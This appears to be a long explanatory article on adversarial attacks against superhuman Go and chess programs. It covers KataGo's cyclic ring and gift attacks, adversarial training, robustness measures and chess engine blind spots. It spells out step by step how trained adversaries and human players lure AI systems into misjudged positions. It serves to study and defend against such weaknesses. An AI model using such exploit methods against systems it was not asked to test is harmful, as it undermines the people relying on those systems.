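To test whether any sufficiently strange play would confuse KataGo, the researchers wrote several simple attackers by hand. One played at random, another played random moves around the edge of the board, and a third mirrored its opponent's moves. The edge player won 45% of its games as White against ordinary KataGo without search, mostly because of komi. None of the attackers did well once KataGo used 4 visits or had the patch.

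Early in training, the adversary won in no consistent way, mostly because the early KataGo networks often miscounted liberties. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating the strongest network, playing without search, by getting it to build a large group with few liberties. The adversary surrounded this group with single stones that KataGo could have taken at once, and KataGo failed to detect that the group was running out of liberties. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps the adversary mostly built rings, and towards the end of training, at around 500 million, it learned to build rings whose capture was more moves away. It started to win consistently against victims that used a lot of search only after that.

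The ring seems to be essential. On smaller boards, the adversary won only at 12 by 12 and above, the same sizes at which it built rings.

### One game, from the small group to the capture

On the team's *Game analysis* web page, Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, goes through a typical game. KataGo, with the passing patch and 1,600 visits a move, played Black. A slightly earlier version of the cyclic adversary played White with 600 visits.

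White opened badly. By move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a human in KataGo's position would have had a large advantage in a high-level match. At move 20 White began making a small square group of four stones in one quarter of the board. The group was dead by normal standards. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and let KataGo take over the rest of the centre. Pelrine suspects that this makes the later stages easier for White, because KataGo's position in the centre is so strong that it can apparently ignore a number of moves there without harm.

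At move 74 White began to use the dead stones. Over more than a hundred moves, it placed stones around KataGo's position in the top left. KataGo's black stones there joined into a ring, with the small white group inside it and the new white stones outside.

Players normally don't need to hurry to capture dead stones, since their owner can't save them. But the stones are dead only as long as the stones enclosing them are safe. Once White had surrounded the ring from outside, the ring was in a capturing race. The white stones inside occupied points that could have been its liberties, and White's moves outside removed others, yet KataGo kept playing elsewhere.

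KataGo made the decisive mistake at move 189, when it could still have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Pelrine says any human of KataGo's normal strength would find such a move trivially, and even someone who had been playing for a few months might. KataGo played elsewhere, and the ring could no longer escape. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

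Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In every one it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo save the ring. Sometimes this was because the adversary's search modelled KataGo as a player that doesn't search, and so predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, usually with moves that would also make sense for a player with a big lead who was routinely tidying up. KataGo's occasional wins are therefore weak evidence that it recognised the danger.

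### A confident error in one direction

KataGo typically rates its chances of winning above 99% for most of a game against the adversary, often until one move before the capture. If those estimates were accurate, it would lose about 1% of games, but at 4,096 visits it lost about 97% of them.

Wang and colleagues measured how bad the estimates were at each stage of the game. They used a standard penalty for forecasts,

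penalty = −ln q

where q is the probability that KataGo gave to the eventual winner. Saying 50% costs 0.69, while giving the winner only a 1% chance costs 4.6. In games that KataGo won against itself or lost to itself, the average penalty gives a baseline for normal forecasting. In games it lost to the adversary, the penalty was well above this baseline for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end.

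In some games, KataGo's estimate of its winning chances swings back and forth before it settles. In one example from *Game analysis*, KataGo played White with 4,096 visits. It estimated its chances at 91% at move 248, under 1% on its next turn, and above 99% by move 254. The estimate fell below 1% again at move 266, returned to 99% at move 268, and dropped below 1% at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the group. These swings happened during a ko fight, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone on the same spot. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly.

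In the positions this adversary sets up, the network nearly always mistakes a lost position for a won one. A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a discussion on the Online-Go forum, argues that a network that hasn't learned a concept will err in both directions at least some of the time, so it might also mistake a won position with a ring in it for a lost one. That may well be true of rings in general.

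### What changes inside the network

To find out whether KataGo was reacting to the ring itself, the researchers made pairs of nearly identical positions. One position in each pair had a complete ring. In the other, they broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone or two neighbouring stones, or by moving one stone a single point. They chose changes that left the same groups alive or dead, kept the best next moves the same, and shifted the score by at most a point. In pairs where the ring was doomed, many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions completely differently.

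They then ran both boards through the network, without any search, and compared the results layer by layer. Each layer of KataGo's network turns the board into 256 channels, which are grids with one number, called an activation, for each point on the board. For one pair of boards from a real game, the activations were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board.

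Several comparisons link these channels to rings. The same channels stood out in a simple position the researchers built by hand. They differed less between two positions where the ring was safe either way. When the ring was already broken in both positions, moving a stone had no unusual effect on them. KataGo's developers had meanwhile started training it on some cyclic positions, and a network trained this way differed from the original in the same channels.

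This is good evidence that the network responds to the group's shape and not just to general oddness on the board, but it doesn't explain how the misjudgement arises. Wang and colleagues warn that the channels may not be its root cause, partly because the networks with extra training begin to diverge from the original in earlier layers. They suggest intervening on the channels but haven't shown that this would correct KataGo's evaluation.

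### Other programs and human attackers

An attack that works on only one network might depend on accidents of that network's training. The pass attack depended on such accidents to some extent. As its adversary kept training against the strongest KataGo network, the adversary's win rate against an earlier KataGo network fell to about 22%.

The researchers tested the cyclic adversary against two other open-source Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without any further training. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. Both programs ran with enough search to beat KataGo at a probably superhuman level. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). These rates are low, but even the best humans almost never beat such programs, and the adversary was at a further disadvantage because its search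 still predicted KataGo's replies rather than its actual opponent's.

People did much better. Pelrine studied the adversary's game records and then used the method without help from a computer. It takes some skill, because the attacker has to do several things at once:

- set up a small group and get the program to surround it;
- surround the resulting ring without alerting the program;
- make sure of the capture before the program defends;
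- hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

*Human games*, another page on the team's website, lists the results. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest available on KGS, an online Go server. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits, and won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits.

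Pelrine then gave JBXKata005 a head start of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. Shin Jin-seo, with a two-stone head start against KataGo, still lost one of their three games. A top professional with nine extra stones would beat any opponent practically every time. The two matches differed in hardware, time limits and the version of KataGo, but those differences can't explain a gap this large. Pelrine needed only to survive long enough to capture a ring, without having to outplay the program over the whole board as Shin did.

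Other people have reproduced the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. In one early attempt, a player on the Online-Go forum got a KataGo bot to give up a large group but lost the game by neglecting the rest of the board. A later post in the discussion shows a win against a KataGo bot with 50 playouts (search steps) a move. That is a weak setting for KataGo, but the bot would still normally beat almost any amateur.

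People can copy the attack, which rules out some explanations for it. A human could hardly have carried it over to new games and other programs if the adversary had relied on a memorised sequence of moves, or on a meaningless pattern of stones that happens to trigger errors in KataGo's network. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes the strategy as simple and human-interpretable. It is a general plan that works on a range of programs, provided the attacker knows enough Go to carry it out.

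*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an online explainer of the research, argues that programs that lose to humans in this way aren't superhuman. That depends partly on the definition. KataGo easily qualifies if "superhuman" means stronger than any human in normal play, but the version Pelrine played doesn't qualify if it means that no human can beat it consistently.

### A novice beats the adversary

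Tony Wang, one of the lead researchers and a novice at Go, played the adversary twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, so it isn't simply a very strong player. He also beat the adversary that had learned the pass attack, by more than 250 points in both games.

To get a larger sample, the researchers put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. It played more than 2,300 games and finished with a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. KataGo without search is far stronger than that, but loses to the adversary every time.

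The comparison isn't entirely fair to the adversary. When it played people, its search still predicted the moves of KataGo without search, so it may have set traps that only KataGo would fall into. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much, because the adversary often did badly even against other versions of KataGo. Against the patched victim with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. Searching beyond 600 didn't help and may have made it slightly worse.

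## Can the weakness in Go programs be trained away?

The cyclic attack works against a fixed copy of KataGo, which never learns from its losses. KataGo's developers can add the positions it misjudges to its training, a method called adversarial training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The team, which included several of the people who had found the attack, expected Go to be a favourable case for a defence because KataGo was already much stronger than any human and the attacker could only make legal moves. People can also teach a novice to defend against the cyclic attack quite easily, so a superhuman program should be able to learn it.

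### Training on ring positions

Rings are very rare in the games KataGo plays against itself. In December 2022 its developers began starting 0.08% of these games from hand-written positions based on the attack. In these games, one copy of KataGo soon captures the ring or the other saves it, and the value head learns from the result. Players online then found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and the developers added those too. The share of games started this way grew to a few tenths of a percent.

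The new networks stopped losing to the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training, this time against KataGo's May 2023 network, after which it won 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

By December 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this extra training. Tseng and colleagues retrained the adversary again, and it won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. In February 2024, David Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Each win rate also depends on how well the researchers trained that adversary, so the increase doesn't show that KataGo was getting worse.

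All three retrained adversaries still won by capturing a ring, although the shapes differed. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website, describes some of the games. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network gets it to build an unusually large, oblong ring. In one game, KataGo, using 65,536 visits a move, completed the ring at move 198. The adversary had already surrounded the ring by then, and the move made KataGo's loss certain. The adversary captured the ring at move 233.

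The extra training did make the attack harder for people to carry out. Pelrine, who had almost always beaten a KataGo-based bot with the original method, needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. In many of the failed attempts, KataGo responded to the danger in time. In the successful one, Pelrine created a diversion by threatening to cut off the tail of KataGo's ring, a valuable capture, with a move that also removed one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail and was still well ahead. It could then have saved the ring by capturing some of the stones inside, but it played elsewhere.

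The larger ring was easier to copy. Pelrine beat the same network with it on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. After a year of extra training, the original attack no longer reliably worked against KataGo, but a strong player who knew that rings in general caused trouble could still find one that worked after a lot of study and several lost games.

### The gift attack

To encourage a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from a much earlier version of the original adversary, one that hadn't yet learned to build rings. It found a new weakness and won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. The researchers estimate that this network becomes superhuman at 64 visits.

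The attack depends on a rule against repetition. Without one, two players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. Most rule sets therefore include a superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position. Under positional superko, a position counts as repeated if the stones are arranged the same way, regardless of whose turn it is.

Imagine three neighbouring points in a row, A, B and C, at the edge of an enemy group. KataGo has a stone on B, and A and C are empty.

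1. KataGo plays on A, making a pair of stones whose only liberty is C.
2. The adversary plays on C and captures the pair.
3. The stone on C now has a single liberty, at B, so KataGo would like to play there and capture it.

That last move would leave one KataGo stone on B and nothing on A or C, the same arrangement as before step 1, so positional superko forbids it. The adversary can play on B on its next turn, which makes A an eye. If this is the group's second eye, the dead group comes alive.

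KataGo can get around the ko rule if it has a big enough threat elsewhere on the board. It makes the threat, the adversary answers, and the recapture is then legal because the board has changed. The adversary therefore has to leave KataGo few such threats.

In one game described on the team's website, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. The adversary later pushed some stones into KataGo's territory, where correct play would have captured them. From move 206 KataGo repeatedly offered two stones, at first without harm. At move 344 it did so next to an adversary group that already had one eye, and the group came back to life. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the other side of the board and lost.

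It's hard to see why KataGo offers the stones at all. It trained with superko rules, and one of the network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. Offering them wouldn't gain anything even without the rule. One plausible explanation is that superko so rarely affects the right move that training has done little to teach the network when it does.

Searching deeper helps more against the gift attack than against the cyclic attacks. Pelrine copied the gift attack when KataGo used a single visit, but people tried several times at 256 and 512 visits and failed. They could set up the right positions, but KataGo didn't give away the stones. The damage comes within a few moves of the gift, so a modest search can find it, whereas a ring of stones may be impossible to save long before it is captured.

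The gift attack matters mainly because it doesn't involve rings of stones. After KataGo had trained for a year on one known weakness, an adversary with a different starting point found another.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers mainly wanted to make a strong Go program, so they devoted little of its training to these positions. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough defence, alternating between training an adversary and training a victim to resist it.

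The researchers started with the June 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, which was meant to preserve its ordinary strength. Once the victim's win rate stopped improving, the researchers froze it and trained the adversary against it. They stopped training the adversary when it won most of its games at a chosen search level or had used up its compute budget, and then began the next round. There were nine rounds, and nobody had to write positions by hand.

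Each victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against. With at least 16 visits, it also usually beat all the earlier adversaries. But its win rate seldom reached 100%, even though its opponent was playing a strategy that loses to amateurs. It also remained vulnerable with very few visits.

The adversaries kept finding new ways to win. The ninth, trained against the final victim, won 59% of its games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the team's website, this adversary typically gets the victim to build a ring around a small diamond of four stones. Every adversary in the series attacked a ring, but the attacks differed in details such as the ring's size, its place on the board and the stones inside it. The victim had to learn to defend against each attack more or less separately,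 although a person who can defend against one has little trouble with the others.

The ninth adversary descended from eight others that had trained against each earlier version of the victim. An outside attacker might not have that advantage, so the researchers also trained two adversaries that had never played against those versions.

The first of these adversaries started from the same early point as the gift adversary. It won 81% of its games against the final victim at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the compute that went into training the victim. It didn't start with a cyclic strategy, but it found one. The researchers call it the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, the Go term for a stone or group with only one liberty left.

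Its rings contain many bamboo joints, a shape in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. This is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner can play on the other. In one game the adversary spent more than a hundred moves surrounding such a ring and then threatened to split the joints. KataGo connected each time, but each connection filled one of the ring's liberties. Its third reply, at move 222, allowed the adversary to capture the whole ring on the next move. Tseng and colleagues point out that a person would only have to avoid filling that liberty, for instance by making one of the many available captures.

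The second outside adversary started from the original cyclic adversary and won about 91% of its games at 512 visits. It passes on its first few turns. When KataGo plays White, it could pass in reply and win on komi, but one of its default settings prevents this. Changing the setting defeats this adversary, although the researchers think they would then have found a different one.

Both outside attacks nearly stopped working when the victim searched more. At 4,096 visits, the atari adversary won 4% of its games and the passing adversary won 5%. But the original adversary still won 72% of its games against the undefended network at ten million visits.

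The defence also seems to have weakened the victim in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended June 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim. Although optimal play is both strong and unexploitable, a network of limited size that spends nearly a fifth of its games on a strange opponent may well get worse against normal ones.

### What the attacks and defences cost

The table lists the main attacks, with Tseng and colleagues' figures for training on V100 graphics processors. Most adversaries began as a copy of an earlier one, so the last column gives only the new training.

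| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's total training (GPU-days) | New training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 network | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 2,223 |
| May 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 | 1,155 |
| December 2023 network | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 1,098 |
| December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | 1,701 |
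| May 2024 network | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 293 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 7,337 | 5,114 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Atari | 512 | 81% | 1,401 | 1,237 |
| Victim after nine rounds | Opening passes | 512 | 91% | 2,434 | 211 |

For comparison, the June 2022 network took about 21,700 GPU-days to train and the May 2024 network about 41,500. By these estimates, the original attack used 10% as much compute as its victim's training. Wang and colleagues put the figure at 14% because they assumed KataGo's training took less compute.

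*Beyond the Board*, the team's LessWrong summary of the work, describes the new attacks as harder to find than the original and says they took more compute. That is true of the cyclic attacks on KataGo's own networks if we count all the training behind each adversary, and most of them also won less often than the original. But an attacker who already has an old adversary only has to do the new training. For the attack that beat the May 2024 network, that training took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network itself.

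The atari adversary's results show that whether the weakness can be trained away depends heavily on how much the victim searches. After about 500 GPU-days of training, the adversary was winning over 60% of its games against a victim using 256 visits, sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended network. A similar result at 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times as much compute, largely because each training game takes more compute when the victim searches more. Beyond that, the adversary's progress stalled.

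Defending against an attack that someone has already found takes much less compute. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. KataGo's own defence probably took even less. Its training between December 2022 and May 2024 took roughly 18,400 GPU-days, so if 0.3% of that went to games from the special positions, the defence took about 55 GPU-days. But the developers needed other people to find the attacks. A developer who wants to find them before attackers do also needs compute for the search.

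### Harder to beat, but not robust

Tseng and colleagues use three definitions of robustness, and the defended programs do better on some than on others.

"Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" defines human robustness in terms of an observer who knows everything about the game. The observer may pick any moments and let a person of ordinary skill choose the move instead of the program. If the person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result, the program is not human-robust. The word "intentionally" excludes beginners who capture dead stones out of habit and happen to save a ring by doing so. All the defended programs fail this test. An amateur could nearly always save the game against the cyclic attacks by capturing the group inside the ring in time, and against the gift attack by not offering the gift.

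Training-compute robustness is the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of its games against a victim while using no more compute per move than the victim does. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because an undiscovered attack may need less compute. For a win rate of one half, the compute used to train the victim is always an upper limit, because a copy of the victim would win half the games. The attacks in the table needed far less compute than that.

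The third definition, inference-compute robustness, concerns how quickly a program's results against an adversary improve as it searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly its results improve against a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. By this measure, the defended programs do fairly well against the gift and atari adversaries but poorly against the strongest cyclic ones.

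The nine rounds could reasonably encourage a defender. The final victim resisted both outside attacks at 4,096 visits, and it had learned to handle every adversary it trained against. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers can find more efficient ways to produce such attacks.

But low win rates for two adversaries are weak evidence that a program is safe. The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the same victim at the same 4,096 visits, so the victim had a weakness that the outside adversaries had failed to find. The victims from rounds five, six and eight had also looked robust, because their own adversaries did badly against them. The ninth adversary then beat all three, even at high visit counts, which suggests that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

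The more worrying result is how poorly the training generalized. The victims had thousands of chances to learn that a surrounded ring can die, yet they still misjudged rings with slightly different stones inside. A person who could defend only against the exact positions in a textbook would not seem to have understood the idea. Wu gives a similar account in his interview with Go Magic. Capturing races vary in the number and kind of liberties, the size of the eyes, the presence of a ko and the number of groups, and these features combine in too many ways for anyone to supply examples of them all. Networks seem to need many examples of each variation, while people can often learn the general idea from a few.

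All these defences also leave the victim fixed while the adversary trains against it. Tseng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting the victim keep learning during the attack or training it against a population of opponents with different strategies.

### KataGo's newer networks

KataGo has become considerably stronger since the May 2024 network. Its training website announced a strong new network in March 2026 and a larger one in April. By July, the April network was the strongest with a reliable rating. A researcher had trained the March network mostly on KataGo's public data, so it presumably learned from some of the special ring positions too.

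In the summer of 2026 KataGo also released networks based on transformers, the design behind most large language models. AI Sensei, a company that offers computer analysis of Go games, claims in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the new networks misread complicated fights less often, but it gives no figures and doesn't mention rings. The new design alone is unlikely to remove the weakness, since a transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained from scratch also lost most of its games to a cyclic adversary.

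In the interview that Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he called the problem "still unsolved" and expects some large rings with the right combination of features to keep fooling it. The interview came out before the transformer networks, so it doesn't show how they behave. The developers are still looking for mistakes to train KataGo on. Morse told Lantz in August 2026 that members of an online computer Go group collect positions it misreads for this purpose.

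There appears to be no published test of any of KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks against an adversary trained specifically to beat them. The ratings on KataGo's website come from games between its own networks, not from games against opponents trained to set up rings or collect gifts. Given the earlier results, a newly trained adversary would probably still find a weakness, but nobody knows how much compute it would need or how much search KataGo would need to stop it.

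## Do chess engines have blind spots that an opponent can use?

Chess engines also misjudge whole classes of positions, and players have known about some of these errors for decades. It is less clear whether anyone can still use these errors to beat a top engine from the normal starting position, as people have done in Go.

### Beyond the horizon

A chess engine looks ahead through possible moves and replies until it has to stop, then estimates who is better in the positions it reached. *Chess AI* (2021) explains that Stockfish's programmers originally wrote the formula for this estimate by hand, using features such as the placement and activity of the pieces. In version 12 they introduced a small neural network trained to predict the formula's result after a moderately deep search.

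Anything that happens after the search stops can affect the engine's choice only through this estimate. Suppose an engine searches ten half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) and finds that it will lose a trapped bishop, worth about three pawns, on the tenth. If it first gives up a pawn with a move the opponent has to answer, it loses the bishop on the twelfth half-move instead, beyond the end of the search. The search now shows a loss of one pawn rather than three, so the engine gives up the pawn and later loses the bishop as well. The computer scientist Hans Berliner named this the horizon effect in 1973.

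Modern engines search much deeper and continue past their usual stopping point while there are captures to resolve, which removes the simplest cases. But in game eight of the 2004 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik relied on preparation with an engine that had at first shown him winning. His opponent, Peter Leko, let his own engine search for longer, and it found that Leko's attack led to checkmate. Leko won, though engines now solve that position easily.

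### A fortress that search doesn't solve

In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces sets up a barrier that the other side can never break. Locked pawns often form part of the barrier, because pawns that block each other can't move and the pieces behind them can't get through. An engine may report a huge advantage in such a position even though the game is a draw.

The physicist Roger Penrose published a well-known example. Chess players name each square by its column (a to h) and its row (1 to 8, counted from White's side). White is to move, and the pieces stand as follows:

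- White: king e2; pawns a2, b3, c4 and c6.
- Black: king a6; queen a5; rooks a4 and b5; bishops e5, f4 and g3; pawns a3, a7, b4, b6 and c5.

By the usual count (queen 9, rook 5, bishop 3, pawn 1), Black is 29 points ahead. But Black's queen and rooks have no moves, because pawns and other black pieces block them. All of Black's pawns are blocked too. The only empty square next to Black's king is b7, which White's pawn on c6 guards. Black can therefore move only its three bishops. They all stand on dark squares, which bishops can't leave, so they can't attack White's king or pawns, which all stand on light squares.

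White can keep moving the king between light squares. After fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw. White has seven legal moves in the starting position. The four king moves all draw, but the three pawn moves open the barrier and lose, even though two of them capture a rook.

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, gave this position to a version of AlphaZero with a relatively short training run. Its policy head rated all legal moves about equally. Its value head predicted a win for White, but after a search the estimate changed to a loss. The position is a draw.

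They also tested variants on a web version of Stockfish, which is weaker than the full program. Stockfish recognised the draw when Black had one bishop, but not when Black had two. It also recognised the draw when Black had one bishop and three extra pawns, but not when a fourth pawn was added. All four positions are draws. In another variant, White can force checkmate in five moves, but Stockfish still rated Black as winning.

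Search can't easily correct this error, because the draw by the fifty-move rule may be a hundred half-moves away, and the bishops can reach a vast number of new arrangements before then. At the end of almost every line, the engine still has to estimate the position, and Black still has far more pieces.

### A team of AlphaZeros

Zahavy and colleagues collected 53 such positions, including fortresses and variants of Penrose's puzzles, to find out why they are hard. They counted a puzzle as solved if the program's estimate of the result was close enough to the true one. AlphaZero solved 3.6% of the set when it searched a million positions per puzzle. They then retrained it, starting half of its self-play games from these and other puzzles without giving it the solutions, and it solved 96%.

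The original 3.6% may be too low, because the paper elsewhere gives 41% for what appears to be the same test and doesn't explain the difference. The result on unfamiliar positions is more informative. When the researchers trained AlphaZero on 36 randomly chosen puzzles, it solved 88% of the other 17, many of which were variants of the training positions. When they left out one of Penrose's positions and all its variants, it solved only 12% of the omitted puzzles. Similarly, training KataGo on ring positions helped much less against new attacks than against familiar ones.

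Zahavy and colleagues then trained a team of ten players that share one network. An extra input sets which player the network plays as. Nine of the ten receive a reward for putting their pieces on different squares from the others, while the tenth learns only from the results of games. The idea is that players with different experience will have different blind spots.

The table compares the team with AlphaZero and Stockfish 15 on three sets of puzzles. The challenge set contains 15 puzzles that take several correct moves to solve. Chess enthusiasts collected the 200 Talkchess puzzles because they were hard for engines. Stockfish had 20 minutes a move, and the AlphaZero programs searched 100 million positions.

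| Puzzles | Stockfish 15 | AlphaZero | Team, one player chosen by a rule | Team, at least one player correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose and fortresses | 57% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Challenge set | 51% | 30% | 42% | 53% |
| Talkchess | 88% | 66% | 78% | 84% |

The last column is an upper limit because picking the right player every time requires already knowing the answer. The rule in the second-to-last column uses only the players' own search results. On the fortress set, that rule did no better than always using the player without the extra reward.

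The team was also stronger than AlphaZero in ordinary games, scoring 57% against it when the researchers used results from other games to choose the best player for each opening. Variety in training helps, but even the whole team missed almost half of the fortress puzzles.

### Catching an engine in a contradiction

Most chess positions don't have a known result to check an engine against. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) instead compare an engine's evaluations of two positions that must have the same value. If the evaluations differ, at least one of them is wrong.

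They used four checks. A position should keep its value when:

- the player has only one legal move and plays it;
- someone rotates or reflects a board with no pawns and no possibility of castling;
- the two sides swap positions, along with the turn to move;
- the engine plays the move it recommends.

The last check allows for small changes, since an engine may become more certain as the game goes on.

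Fluri and colleagues tested Leela on 400,000 middlegame positions from master games, and on 200,000 artificial positions for the rotations and reflections. Leela searched 400 positions for each rating and rated the expected result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Its two ratings differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of the rotation and reflection tests, and in 2.6% of the tests that played its recommended move. They differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% and 0.03% of these tests, respectively.

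Some of these contradictions would matter in a game. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force checkmate.

If an engine's games resemble the test positions, a rate of 0.03% means a contradiction this large would come up about once in 80 games, at 40 moves per game. An opponent who doesn't know where to look can't do much with errors that rare. In the rotation test, a targeted search found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling did, but it rearranged the pieces freely, which a player can't do during a game.

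Searching eight times as many positions cut the number of contradictions by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on how large a difference counted as a contradiction. Stockfish 15.1, with its search limited to make it about as strong as Leela, also failed all four checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two other studies of Stockfish. Méndez and colleagues found contradictions of this kind in a set of more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced them at a search depth of ten half-moves, but found far fewer with deeper searches. For each position they tested, the contradictions disappeared beyond some depth.

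### Misjudging a position is not the same as losing from it

As with the endgame errors of Leela and KataGo, an opponent can profit from a misjudged position only if they can reach it in a real game and the error changes the result. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study of Go programs, shows how hard it can be to reach such a position. The researchers took positions from real games and added one or two pointless stones, usually inside territory that one player had already secured. According to a stronger KataGo search, the stones didn't change who was winning or what the best move was. The researchers then looked for cases where the added stones made a program switch from a good move to a losing one.

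With two added stones, they found at least one such position in 92% of the games they tested against KataGo's network without search. In a set of 19 games, they succeeded in all of them when KataGo used 25 visits and in 13 when it used 50. KataGo probably isn't superhuman with so few visits, so this isn't clear evidence about a superhuman program. Three amateur players checked a sample of the positions from all the experiments and quickly agreed that the added stones were pointless in 90% of cases. When the program had used search, the players could recognise its new move as a mistake 70% of the time.

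An opponent couldn't simply play these stones in a game. Because the players alternate, the altered position could arise only if the program itself wasted a turn by passing or playing one of the pointless stones. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't systematically lead a program into the positions they found, and suggest training an opponent to do it. The cyclic attack on KataGo later used a trained opponent to lead the program into a different kind of position.

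A defender can sometimes lead an opponent into a fortress by offering material. Zahavy and colleagues include a position from a 1970 game in which Hazai, losing as Black, offered his queen. His opponent, A. Petrosian, took it and threw away a winning position, because Black could then lock the pawns. An engine that overvalues material might make the same mistake.

But a fortress only earns a draw. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, an opponent would have to beat Stockfish to show that it is exploitable. Drawing every game by building fortresses would not be enough, because Stockfish would still get the value of the game. The draws would still contradict the forecast that Stockfish beats weak players.

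### Anti-computer chess

Strong players used to win by aiming for positions that engines handled badly. They kept the position closed, avoided tactical fights and built up advantages too slowly for the search to detect. In 2002 Kramnik, then world champion, won two games this way against the program Deep Fritz in an eight-game match that ended in a tie.

In a late human win over a top engine, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka in 2008, when it was the strongest engine. According to Zahavy and colleagues, he closed the position and offered sacrifices, and Rybka pressed too hard for a win and eventually lost.

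An engine that overrates its position can turn a draw into a loss. Suppose a locked position is level, but the engine rates itself three pawns ahead. As the fifty-move limit approaches, it has to choose between a draw, which it rates at 0, and a sacrifice that opens the position. If it rates itself two pawns ahead after the sacrifice, it will sacrifice. If that rating is wrong too, it may now be losing. Rybka's defeat probably involved something like this.

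Such successes became rarer as engines improved. Nakamura more recently used similar tactics to draw with Mittens, an online chess bot, but that is weak evidence about a full-strength engine with plenty of time. *PAWN* (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3692 and estimates that the original Stockfish, rated 2747, would win none of 100 games against it. A human therefore has almost no chance with ordinary play, although KataGo was vulnerable to a specific attack despite its high rating.

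No research paper appears to report a person beating current Stockfish or Leela by anti-computer play from the normal starting position, or anyone training a chess equivalent of Wang and colleagues' cyclic adversary. Someone may have done either without publishing it as research. On the available evidence, current chess engines have blind spots, but nobody has shown that a weak player can use them to win reliably.

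### Why chess might differ from Go

One possible reason weak players don't beat chess engines is that chess has draws. In Go with a komi of 6.5 points, any error that loses enough points turns a win into a loss, whereas a chess engine can make a serious mistake and still draw. Top engines draw so often that Zahavy and colleagues started their matches from positions that strongly favoured one side. But this doesn't explain why weak players don't reliably draw. An amateur who could draw with Stockfish every time would also have found a remarkable weakness, and there seem to be no reports of that either.

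Deep search probably matters more. Stockfish's search judges a move by the opponent's best reply, so one refutation is enough to change its choice. KataGo's search averages many estimates and may take much longer to change. Chess tactics also tend to produce a checkmate or a loss of material within a few moves, and in simple endgames an engine can look up the exact result in a tablebase. Stockfish's contradictions disappear at greater depths, which supports this explanation. Fortresses are harder for Stockfish, but Stockfish 15 still improved on them from 42% to 57% when given twenty minutes a move instead of two.

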